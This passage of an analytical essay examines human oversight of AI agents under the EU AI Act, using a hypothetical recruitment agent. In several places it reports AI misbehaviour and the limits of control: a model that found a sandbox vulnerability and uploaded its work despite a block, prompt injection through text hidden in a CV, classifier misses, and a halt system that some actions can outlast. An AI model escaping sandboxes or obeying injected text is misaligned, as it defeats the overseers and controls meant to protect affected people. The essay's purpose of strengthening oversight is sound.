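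The nurse's second option is a good guide to where support ends. A monitor supports the officer as long as she can open any trace and check the underlying logs without it, and can overrule it whether or not it raised a flag. It has replaced her if she lacks the time, access or instructions to look at anything it did not flag, because the absence of a flag then decides the outcome. It has also replaced her if the provider's instructions require a person to confirm borderline rejections and the employer accepts the monitor's approval instead. The Act does not state this test, and no court has ruled on it, but it is hard to see how someone who fails it could override an output "in any particular situation".

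Passing the test takes hours of the officer's time. If she opens 100 randomly chosen rejections that the monitor did not flag and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unflagged rejections are wrong. There are about 2,500 unflagged rejections a month, so about 75 people a month could still be wrongly rejected. Checking 300 and finding no errors would lower the limit to 1%, or about 25 people, but would take her 20 hours at four minutes each.

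## Choosing when a person steps in

An overseer who understands a trace can still read it too late. The applicant may have had the rejection for a week before the human resources officer discovers that application 1187 did include a certificate. The provider and the employer therefore have to decide at what point in the agent's work she steps in.

Nannini and colleagues think high-risk agents may need people to intervene during actions, review them afterwards and monitor the system continuously. Companies can choose among five arrangements, which the table applies to the recruitment agent. One person works 168 hours a month, or 21 eight-hour days. The hours for the first two arrangements assume 20 seconds per tool call and five minutes per rejection, while those for the last two are rough guesses.

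| Arrangement | What the officer does | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Confirms all 120,000 tool calls before they run | 667 |
| Approval of selected actions | Confirms all 2,700 rejections before the emails go out | 225 |
| Live supervision | Watches the agent at work and interrupts it | 168 |
| Review afterwards | Reads 300 finished cases | 25 |
| Advance limits | Writes rules for the agent, checks how they worked and revises them | 16 |

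### Approving every action

If the officer has to approve every action, the software holds each tool call until she confirms it. She can then block any call that she recognises as harmful on its own, including the first.

Even at 20 seconds a call, the checking would keep four people busy full-time. It would also slow the agent down a lot. The agent finished application 1187 in 68 seconds, and 40 approvals would add more than 13 minutes.

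People also judge requests less carefully after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested people's attention directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed.

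Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. An officer reading about a real applicant may pay more attention. But at 20 seconds a call, she would reach her fiftieth approval in under 17 minutes and have thousands more to do that week.

People who find approvals tiresome also switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed its permission requests or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed. The provider of a recruitment agent can choose not to include a way to bypass approvals, but it can't stop the officer from clicking "confirm" without reading.

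### Moving from tool calls to rejections

If the officer approves only the rejections, her workload falls from 667 hours to 225, or from the work of four people to that of about one and a third. The decisions also become easier to judge, because she decides once whether the employer should reject this person, with the CV, the job requirements and the reasons for the score in front of her, instead of deciding 40 times whether the agent may run a particular search. In application 1187, the CV mentions a forklift licence, but a search returns "No match". That result looks harmless on its own, but seeing it with the CV gives her a reason to open the attachments before the email goes out.

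She also loses some protection. The 300 applications that do not end in a rejection involve about 12,000 tool calls, and nobody would confirm any of them, even if the agent invited the wrong person to an interview. In the other 2,700 cases, she sees the agent's work only at the end, when it may already have overwritten a file or sent a CV to an outside service.

Anthropic's data gives some support for asking people about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its requests to take a single action. However, a plan gives people more to disagree about, including matters of taste, so the figures do not show that an officer would catch more unfair rejections than harmful tool calls.

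Even 225 hours may be more than the employer wants to pay for. A recruiter might need only about five minutes to judge a CV unaided, so the agent would save little more than the clerical work. The employer will be tempted to have the officer review fewer rejections. Suppose she confirms only those that fall within five points of the threshold or rest on a missing document, and that there are 400 of these a month. Her workload drops to 33 hours, but the other 2,300 rejections go out unread. She would not see the rejection of an applicant who deserved 70 points but received 20 because the agent misread the CV, since that score is too far from the threshold. Spain's AI supervision agency would probably object, since it advises that a person should usually validate each action in high-risk uses.

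Software can choose when a person steps in, as it does in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may always read and search files, and it may edit files inside the user's project because the user can review the edits later. An AI classifier checks every other action unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

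Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A recruitment agent's classifier could make the same mistake if it treated a manager's message to "clear the backlog" as permission to reject everyone in it. Anthropic warns that the classifier cannot replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

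Approval also delays the agent, but it need not stop all of the agent's work. Nannini and colleagues propose that the software hold only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. While a rejection awaits the officer's approval, the agent could continue with other applications but could not close that applicant's file. Once she decides, the software would check the held steps again before running them, in case the applicant had sent a certificate in the meantime.

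### Supervising the agent live

In live supervision, the officer watches a display while the agent works and interrupts it if something looks wrong. This works best against errors that repeat. The agent sends about 129 rejections a day. If the search tool breaks one morning and every applicant seems to lack a certificate, the officer might stop the agent after five rejections.

She would rarely prevent the first one. In application 1187, the agent sent the rejection ten seconds after it saved the score, which is too little time to read a CV. Watching the agent is also a full-time job, and the employer would need another person if it ran at night.

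There is little evidence that people often step in while an agent is working. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used agents at work. They identified four kinds of oversight: setting controls before a task, planning the task with the agent, monitoring the agent in real time, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely monitored an agent in real time, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent mid-task often failed, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

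The researchers suspect that the developers could skip live monitoring because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to check. A developer can also usually discard bad code before anyone uses it, but the recruitment agent's tasks, though small too, each end with an email to an applicant.

Usage data from Claude Code suggests that experienced users still step in, but less often at fixed points. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that these users have shifted from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

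That conclusion is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily prevent harm. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Claude also estimated that, among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones.

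An agent can also stop and ask a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. This leaves less for the person watching to catch, but it depends on the agent recognizing when it is uncertain. The recruitment agent took "No match" to mean there was no certificate, so it had no reason to ask.

### Reviewing afterwards

The officer can also review finished cases, correct the mistakes she finds and ask the provider to fix the cause. Reading 300 cases a month at five minutes each takes 25 hours. This kind of review is the best way to notice patterns that can't be seen in a single case, such as a growing penalty for gaps in CVs. But it comes too late to protect the first person affected, and Nannini and colleagues consider review alone insufficient where an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk.

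Dhanorkar and colleagues heard more about this kind of oversight than any other. The developers reviewed code more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many found the work hard because they had not written the code and understood it only superficially. They also had to start the review again after each correction, because an agent told to fix one thing might change others. The officer would face the same problem if she sent application 1187 back with a note about the certificate. The agent might rescore the whole application and this time penalise the gap in the CV, so she would have to compare the new result with the old one.

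The developers coped by taking four shortcuts, each of which has a likely equivalent in hiring:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did. The officer might read that the agent intended to check every attachment and assume that it had.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. The officer might stop reading real cases because the agent had handled 50 test applications well.
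- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd. The officer might scroll through a list of scores.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. The officer might accept its view of a foreign forklift qualification.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than people can check, but they expect them to conflict with the legal duty of oversight. Relying on tests is the easiest shortcut to defend. One developer argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the product's designers wanted. Even then, tests cover only the situations someone thought of, and if the agent writes them, it may build its own misunderstanding into them. The shortcut is riskier in hiring because no test shows whether a rejection was fair in the way that running a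 program shows whether it works in the case tested.

The study covers a small, unusually skilled group of 17 developers, interviewed in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Anthropic now promotes its agent for large tasks that run for hours, which are harder to check in small pieces. If experienced developers needed shortcuts for short tasks in their own field, an officer with less technical knowledge will probably need them too.

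### Setting limits in advance

People can also do much of their oversight before the agent starts. Some developers in the Microsoft study kept lists of things the agent must never delete, or files of standing instructions that they constantly improved. Others accepted the default settings. Several felt they had little control either way, and one said the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off "on a tangent".

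Baum and colleagues develop this kind of preparation into a full method. They start from how organisations delegate work to people. A manager sets goals and restrictions for a new recruiter and assesses the results, without watching the recruiter read every CV. She relies on the recruiter's professional training and on conversation to fill in what she left unsaid. An agent has no such professional training, and talking to it may not change how it behaves. The person in charge therefore has to write down much of what a colleague would already know.

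Baum and colleagues call the written result a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, illustrated here for the recruitment agent.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes, and which comes first if they conflict | Find qualified candidates quickly, but put fair treatment before speed |
| Boundaries on what the agent may do | It may read CVs and earlier applications, but may not search applicants' social media |
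| Considerations for cases that the rules do not settle | A career break is not in itself a sign of poor performance |
| Escalation conditions, under which the agent must hand over to a person | A required document seems to be missing, or rejections of people with career breaks rise above their usual share |

The agenda doesn't have to foresee every situation. Baum and colleagues want it to contain reasons that other reasons can override, because a closed list of rules would fail in the first unusual case. For example, the agent would normally reject an application with a missing licence, but if the CV mentions a licence, the agent has to ask instead.

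A written agenda works only if something makes the agent follow it. Training can make the model responsive to the agenda, and the provider can build restrictions into how the agent makes decisions. Controls outside the agent can block its access to certain tools or pause it when an escalation condition applies. Such controls can apply limits to all 120,000 tool calls as fast as the agent makes them, which no human reviewer could do.

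Oversight then runs in a cycle of specification, action and inspection. The officer writes the agenda and, ideally, tests it on simulated applications. After the agent has worked under the agenda, she compares the agent's actions with it and revises it for the next round. She does some inspections at the end of each day, and does others to look for patterns over months or after the employer's circumstances change.

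Inspection often reveals commitments that nobody thought to write down. Suppose the first agenda doesn't mention career breaks. After a month, the officer sees that the agent has rejected nearly everyone who took parental leave. Each decision had a plausible reason, but the employer would never have accepted the overall result. She adds the consideration about career breaks and a matching escalation condition. Objections from applicants can prompt similar revisions.

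The method's main weakness, which the parental leave example also shows, is that some people are harmed before anyone thinks of the rule. Baum and colleagues call this a specification failure if the agenda was incomplete or unsuitable for the task, and they describe three other ways the cycle can fail.

In a translation failure, the agenda is sound but the technology does not turn it into something the agent can use. The officer writes that the agent must ask whenever a document "seems" to be missing, and the software reduces this to a check for an empty attachments folder. The applicant in case 1187 attached a certificate under a misspelt name, so the folder is not empty and the agent does not ask. In a compliance failure, the agent breaks a limit that the software was supposed to enforce, for instance by sending a rejection through a second email tool that nobody had blocked. In an inspection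 failure, nobody compares the agent's work with the agenda, or the display prevents the comparison.

This division helps to show who must put things right. Baum and colleagues hold the person who sets the agenda responsible for specification failures and careless inspection, and the provider responsible for translation failures, compliance failures and traces that no one could have inspected. They also argue that the person who sets the agenda must answer for harm within her role even if she did everything properly. By this they mean she owes the people affected an explanation, which they explicitly distinguish from blame.

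It is also unsettled whether an employer that writes its own agenda substantially modifies the agent and so takes on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues leave this open. The employer would be safer if the provider's assessment covered the kinds of limits customers may set.

A more basic objection is that limits set in advance create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues accept that the paperwork can become an empty ritual, but they reply that an agenda that gives reasons differs from a completed form, that reading whole sequences of actions differs from keeping records, and that the person in charge remains answerable even if she treated the task as a formality. They claim only that these features make an illusion easier to recognise. Answerability helps little with this, because people usually ask who is answerable after someone has been harmed.

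Their own definition of control offers a more practical check because it requires the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes. Suppose the agent must hand over all rejections within five points of the threshold, and the officer widens the margin to ten. More cases should reach her the next day. If the number stays the same, either there were no rejections between five and ten points from the threshold, which she can look up, or the limit never controlled which cases the agent handed over.

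### Judging the sequence instead of the step

Limits on single actions, such as a ban on searching social media, can't prevent harms that arise only from a combination of actions. *Article 14 at runtime* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Done in that order, the three actions may amount to stealing the data and removing the original.

The recruitment agent could cause a less obvious harm of this kind. Suppose an applicant attaches a letter about a disability and asks for an accessible interview room. At step 12, the agent reads the letter because it has to book the room. At step 30, it emails a summary of the candidate to the hiring manager, which is also part of its job. An officer who approved each step separately would see nothing wrong, but through the two steps together, the manager may learn about the disability before deciding whom to hire.

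*Policies on Paths*, by Kaptein and colleagues, proposes that software outside the agent use rules to judge each step before the agent takes it, taking all earlier steps into account. Each rule has four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step, and a shared record of relevant facts about other agents. It returns the probability that the proposed step would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same probability, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

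Ordinary access permissions are a simple case of such a rule, because they depend only on who is acting and the type of action. They can block all email from the agent, but they can't block only the emails it sends to the manager after reading a medical letter. Instructing the agent not to send those emails makes the breach less likely but doesn't prevent it.

For the disability letter, the rule could be that once the agent has read a health document, any email to the hiring manager about that applicant must wait for the officer's approval. The software only has to record whether the agent has opened a health document for each application, so it doesn't have to reread the whole trace each time. At step 30, it pauses the email and shows the officer the letter and the draft together. She might release a draft that only confirms the interview time.

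In this arrangement, a rule requires human approval when there is a reason for it. Kaptein and colleagues consider this better than relying on approval alone, which produces too many requests and can come after a violation has happened. An attacker could also lead an agent to the approval point through steps that each look innocent.

If several rules apply to the same action, Kaptein and colleagues combine the rules' scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one. Three rules that each return 0.2 give 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.49. The company sets the levels at which the software lets the action through, pauses it or blocks it. Several low scores can therefore combine to stop the agent, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that large sets of rules could block useful work this way. The calculation also assumes that the rules are independent, so it counts one concern three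 times if all three scores reflect only that an email is leaving the company.

The scores also can't be read as probabilities yet, because they express how serious a concern is and have not been checked against actual violations. The three researchers acknowledge this, and two of them work for Kyvvu, a company that sells this kind of software. The researchers recommend first running new rules in a mode that only records what the rules would have done. The officer could then see how many harmless emails the rule on health documents would have delayed.

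Rules on sequences of actions can prevent harm only if the software can check each action before it runs. An employer that rents the recruitment agent may receive only logs, which would let it detect breaches only after they happen. The employer should settle what access it will get with the provider before signing the contract.

Someone also has to think of the dangerous sequence in advance. In the comments on *Article 14 at runtime*, Remy Wehrung argued that it was more fundamental to ask why anyone gave the agent that reads, exports and deletes all three permissions. The author replied that nobody can check whether those permissions are justified without seeing how the agent used them. Both points hold, but Wehrung's question should come first because the answer may make the rule unnecessary. For example, if a member of staff books the accessible rooms, the agent doesn't need to open the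 letter.

Rules that check each application separately also miss harm that builds up across many applications. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can change gradually without any single step reaching the level that triggers an intervention.

### Fitting the work into one job

The employer can combine these arrangements so that each covers a weakness in another. Suppose the officer spends 16 hours a month on the limits, 33 hours confirming the 400 rejections referred to her under the limits, and 25 hours reading 300 of the other 2,300. The total is 74 hours, less than half of her working month. She could have software pause the agent when, for example, ten applicants in a row seem to lack a document, instead of watching the agent live.

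Delaying all rejection emails by one day would let her read about 14 of each day's rejections before they went out. If she found that the agent had overlooked a certificate because of its file name, she could hold the whole day's batch until someone had searched it for the same mistake. Without the delay, her discovery would help only later applicants.

The combination works less well for someone whose case went wrong in a way that the limits don't catch and no other case shares. The officer has about a 13% chance of reading that person's rejection before it goes out. If the employer, or the provider in its risk assessment, judges this chance too low, the officer has to confirm every rejection, which again takes 225 hours.

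## Stopping the agent and reversing its actions

An officer who discovers that the agent has been overlooking certificates has to keep it from repeating the mistake and correct the rejections it has already sent. Article 14(4) covers both tasks. Under point (e), in the European Commission's text, she must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Stopping the agent doesn't correct earlier rejections, so she also needs point (d), under which she must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

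The Act does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what it means for each task the agent performs.

### Why a sudden stop can do harm

Suppose the agent sends a day's 129 rejections in one batch. The tool that searches attachments broke overnight, so no applicant appears to have sent any documents. The officer presses stop after 64 emails, and the software cuts the agent off mid-step.

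The other 65 applicants hear nothing, and if only the agent was keeping track of them, the employer may not notice until they complain. The 64th applicant has received his rejection, but his file is still marked "open" because the agent was stopped before closing it. After a restart, the agent may process him again and send a second rejection or an invitation. The stop also creates unequal treatment, since recruiters will assess the remaining 65 with a working search tool while the first 64 stay rejected because they came earlier in the queue. If the employer fills its vacancies from the remaining 65, it can no longer offer those jobs to the first 64.

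A safe state has to protect the applicants as well as the software. After a stop, the agent should not start on another application, and it should finish or cancel its work on the current one so that the file matches what the applicant has been told. The software should also cancel any requests the agent has sent to other systems that have not yet been carried out, such as emails waiting on the mail server or a licence check requested from another company's agent. The officer then needs a list of the 64 rejections and the 65 open cases, and the employer should keep the vacancies open until someone has rechecked the rejections.

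The provider can prepare for a stop between steps by having the software record an action before the agent takes it. In application 1187, the agent sent the email at step 39 and closed the file at step 40. If the software wrote "rejection being sent" in the file before step 39, the note would show the officer which case to check if the agent were stopped between the two steps.

An orderly stop, which lets the agent finish the current application, can take about a minute. That delay is acceptable if a search tool has broken, but not if the agent is sending CVs to a stranger, so the officer needs an immediate stop as well.

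### What can be undone

To reverse one of the 64 rejections, the officer has to reopen the file, have the application scored again and write to the applicant. If the agent keeps notes on past decisions, someone also has to delete its notes on that rejection, or they may affect how it assesses later applicants.

Other actions are easier to reverse, or cannot be reversed at all. Nannini and colleagues count emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and code releases to live systems as irreversible. They propose confirmation before high-impact actions, undo functions where technically feasible, and automation limits that the deployer can adjust. The provider of the recruitment agent could match safeguards to actions as follows.

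| Action | What it takes to put right | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Change an applicant's status | One click, if the software kept the old status | Undo |
| Send a rejection | A second email and a fresh assessment, while the job is still open | Delay before the email leaves |
| Send the hiring manager a summary that mentions a disability | Nothing, because the manager has read it | Confirmation beforehand |
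| Delete an application permanently | Nothing, because no copy exists | No permission |

The rejection counts here as correctable with some effort, although nobody can unsend the email, because what matters to the applicant is whether she can still get the job. A wrong rejection is fairly easy to correct the next morning but nearly impossible once someone else has signed the contract.

The provider's design also affects which class an action falls into. For example, overwriting a file is easy to undo if the software keeps every version, but irreversible if it keeps only one copy. Where an action remains irreversible, the choice between requiring confirmation and withholding permission depends on whether the agent needs the action for its job. The agent has to send managers summaries of candidates, but it does not need to delete applications, since staff can do that on the few occasions when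 the law requires it.

### Withholding permission instead of giving instructions

A provider can instruct the model never to delete an application, or give the agent no tool for deleting one. Nannini and colleagues regard such an instruction as a suggestion, which the model may not follow. An applicant could hide text in a CV that tells the agent to ignore its instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, or the model could fail to follow them without any attack. If the agent has no deletion tool, the model can still generate a request to delete an application, but no software will carry it out.

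Their example is an agent that summarises someone's emails. It needs to read the inbox, so its connection to the mail system should allow only reading. The recruitment agent could be allowed to draft rejections but not send them. Separate mail software would send each draft after a day unless the officer had stopped it, and the model would be unable to shorten the delay.

Nannini and colleagues also suggest that the agent receive login credentials only for the action it is about to take. This makes the agent easier to stop, too. If it needs a new credential for each application, the officer can halt it by refusing to issue the next one, even if the model doesn't respond to a stop command.

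An agent can do harm with the permissions it properly holds, and current defences do not prevent this, according to a survey that Nannini and colleagues cite. For example, an agent that is allowed to score and reject applicants can reject all of them.

Technical barriers can also fail. OpenAI describes a model that tried to upload its work to GitHub, a site for sharing code, from a sandbox designed to block outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and made the upload, whereas earlier models had stopped trying. A barrier that stopped one model may therefore fail against its replacement, so the provider should test it again with each new model. Setting the mail server and the database to reject the agent's login is also safer, because an agent that escapes its sandbox still cannot use them.

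The case also supports judging sequences of actions as a whole, as OpenAI concludes. Software that counted the attempts to get around the block could have paused the run.

### Stopping part of the work

The officer rarely needs to stop the whole agent. Suppose 40 of the 65 unprocessed applicants want jobs that require a certificate, and the other 25 want office jobs that require only a CV. The broken search tool affects only the 40. Point (e) lets her "intervene in the operation" instead of interrupting the system, so holding those 40 applications would be enough.

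To pause only the steps that rely on a broken tool, the software has to record which steps use which results. The same record lets it pause only the steps that depend on a pending approval. Nannini and colleagues argue that a system that blocks all work whenever one action needs attention gives organisations a reason to cut back on oversight.

The method can miss that one action affects another when no data passes between them. Suppose the warehouse job has five interview places, and the agent gives away the last one while another warehouse applicant's rejection is on hold. The software doesn't hold the invitation, because the invitation used no data from the held case. The officer's decision on that case may then come too late for the applicant to get an interview. The provider has to specify in the software that applications for the same vacancy depend on each other.

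### When nobody foresaw the danger

Gardhouse and colleagues object that someone has to foresee what should trigger an emergency stop. This applies mainly to automatic stops, since the officer can press the button for a reason nobody foresaw, provided she notices that something is wrong.

Some automatic triggers also need less foresight than the objection assumes, because they respond to how many actions the agent takes, whatever the cause. A limit of 150 rejections a day would stop an agent that began to reject the whole backlog, whether because of a manager's careless message or hidden text in a CV. But it would miss the broken search tool, because the agent handles only about 143 applications a day and could reject them all without reaching the limit. A trigger that responds to ten missing documents in a row would catch that fault, but only if someone had thought to check for them.

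Their other objection is that an irreversible action may leave no safe state to return to. The best reply is to prevent the agent from taking such actions. An agent that can't delete applications or withdraw job offers doesn't need a way to undo those actions. A coding agent can release its work to a test copy of a product, while a person handles releases to the live version.

This reply works as long as the agent remains useful without the irreversible actions. An agent that balances an electricity grid can't do its job without them, because it has to switch power and each switch takes effect at once. To answer the objection, its provider would have to limit the effect of any single action or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

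Inaction can also be irreversible. If an applicant's invitation sits in a halted queue until after the interview date, she loses her chance just as if the agent had rejected her. Nannini and colleagues want providers to document the consequences of not performing an action, including any time limits. For the recruitment agent, this document should show the officer which cases to take over first after a stop.

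### A precedent in algorithmic trading

EU law already regulates systems that act faster than people can follow. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* applies to investment firms whose software decides the timing, price and quantity of trades. It does not require a person to approve each order. Most of its requirements have an equivalent for the recruitment agent.

| What an investment firm must have | Equivalent for the recruitment agent |
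|---|---|
| Limits on the number, price and value of orders, set before launch | A maximum number of rejections a day |
| Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person restarts the system | A pause after ten missing documents in a row, until the officer restarts the agent |
| Alerts within five seconds of a relevant event | An immediate message to the officer about the pause |
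| A "kill functionality" that immediately cancels any or all unexecuted orders | A button that cancels every rejection still waiting to leave |
| A way to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order | A separate login for each agent |
| A way to shut down without causing disorderly trading, with yearly tests of the arrangements | A tested procedure for reaching a safe state |

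The kill function cancels only unexecuted orders. It can't reverse a completed trade, just as a stop button can't recall a delivered email. Such a button is therefore useful only if there is a delay before actions take effect. If an agent sends each rejection as soon as it scores the applicant, there is almost nothing left to cancel, whereas a one-day delay would leave about 129 emails that could still be stopped.

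The five-second limit applies to the alert. According to the companion rules for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, real-time monitoring is effective only if alerts are almost instantaneous. Staff must then act as soon as possible, but they have no fixed deadline. Software detects the problem and blocks orders that exceed the limits, which contains the losses while people decide what to do. Article 14 sets no comparable time limits, but a provider could divide the work between software and people in the same way.

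The trading rules are more specific than the AI Act about the people involved. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and must either have access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. Both the trader in charge and a risk control function must monitor trading in real time, and risk control staff must not be subordinate to the trader. An employer with only one human resources officer has no second person to monitor the agent, and the officer may report to a manager who wants vacancies filled quickly.

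The European Securities and Markets Authority, or ESMA (2026), which supervises the EU's financial markets, published a non-binding briefing on these rules in February. The briefing, which appears in regalert.today's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), advises that a firm using another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent or help. An employer that rents the recruitment agent should insist on the same ability. The provider's stop button can bring the agent to an orderly halt, but if the provider can't be reached, the employer should be able to block the agent's login to its mail server. ESMA also calls it good practice to consider retesting an algorithm after any change to its kill switch's logic.

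The comparison fails in several respects. Software can check an order's price and quantity against a numerical limit, but no number shows that a rejection is unfair. A firm can often offset a mistaken purchase by selling again, at a loss it can measure and bear itself, whereas a mistaken rejection harms the applicant. An investment firm is also solely responsible for its compliance, even when it buys the algorithm, while the AI Act divides the duties between provider and deployer.

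The trading rules also did not prevent every failure. Nordic markets suffered a flash crash in 2022. When ESMA and national authorities later reviewed the controls that firms apply before sending orders, they found that most firms had them but that practices often diverged and were "not always robust". Still, the precedent shows that EU legislators have accepted oversight without approval of every action when limits, alerts, a kill function and knowledgeable staff are in place instead. That supports the moderate reading of Article 14, although courts need not interpret one law in light of the other.

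### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a system of the same name that stops agents and other AI jobs in OpenAI's own research. OpenAI says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how OpenAI stops a job. AI monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and, depending on the risk, either raise an alert or have the job paused directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. A model generates text only when it receives a request, so the next time the job makes one, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI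 aims to make the stop immediate.

The model cannot influence any of this, which matters if training has taught it to evade oversight. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default, so an agent would gain nothing by disabling it. The same default would cause some delay for an employer using a recruitment agent, but if an agent keeps a power grid stable, refusing its requests could cause the accident the default was meant to prevent.

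At the speed at which application 1187 was processed, an agent could make about 20 more tool calls in 35 seconds, enough to send one more rejection. An agent working on 50 applications at once could send about 23 rejections. A program that the agent had already started on another computer might also keep running, because Control Room stops the model's output but not the effects of earlier output. Stopping the output alone therefore doesn't bring the system to a halt in a safe state, as Article 14 requires.

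The 35 seconds also start only when a person decides to stop the job or a monitor triggers the stop. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, and being able to stop it faster would not have changed their advice.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not the models it supplies to customers. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate means of taking those models out of service, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats external deployment as a separate stage with its own protections. The employer in the example can't press OpenAI's button, but it may be affected if OpenAI does. If the supplier withdraws the model at noon, the recruitment agent will halt after 64 rejections, even though no one at the employer decided to stop it. The provider should test what its agent leaves behind when the model stops responding.

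## Selecting and training the people who oversee

A stop button protects applicants only if the human resources officer recognises a fault and is allowed to press the button. Two articles of the Act deal with preparing people for such work. Article 4 covers AI literacy in general, while Article 26(2) sets much more demanding requirements for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

| | Article 4 | Article 26(2) |
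|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Deployers of high-risk systems |
| Whom it covers | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the company's behalf | The people assigned to oversee |
| What the company must do | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Level each person must reach | None | Whatever the oversight requires |
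| When it applies | Since 2 February 2025, in its present wording since 27 July 2026 | From 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III |

Suppose the employer offers all its recruiters a sensible course on AI, and one learns little from it. The employer has probably still complied with Article 4. If it then assigns that recruiter to oversee the recruitment agent, it breaches Article 26(2), because she lacks the necessary competence. A certificate of attendance is therefore good evidence of compliance with Article 4 but weak evidence of compliance with Article 26(2).

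### How the amendment changed Article 4

Until July 2026, Article 4 required providers and deployers to do their best to give their staff "a sufficient level of AI literacy". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that they must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still consider what their staff already know, where the AI will be used and whom it will affect.

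The old duty already required only effort, since companies had to meet it only to their "best extent". But an authority could still ask whether staff had reached a sufficient level, whereas now it can ask only whether the company chose suitable measures. The new sentence refers to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, so an employer can't use it to excuse an incompetent overseer under Article 26(2).

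In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the change. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty would not suit every type of company, and data indicated that it added a burden, particularly for smaller firms. The legislators added that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible penalties. According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission's original November 2025 proposal would have gone further by replacing the mandatory duty. The German learning platform KI-Campus, in *EU AI Act* (2026), welcomed the decision to adjust the duty instead of removing it.

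The argument about small firms is convincing for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. The argument about strategic priorities is weaker, because companies that already prioritise AI literacy had little to fear from the old duty, and the others needed it. The think tank Interface objected instead, in an earlier text of *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), that companies would still struggle to work out what the duty meant in practice. The amended article partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to publish practical examples and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, to recommend common objectives.

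The European Commission's existing advice is flexible. The 2025 version of its *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers written for the old wording, recommends that companies give staff a general understanding of AI and base their training on whether they are providers or deployers and on the risks of their particular systems. Companies don't have to test their employees or obtain certificates. The Commission is stricter about high-risk systems, saying that giving overseers the instructions for use is not enough and that a person who checks a system's work needs skills specific to that system. It also publishes more than 40 examples of companies' literacy programmes, but warns that copying one does not create a presumption of compliance.

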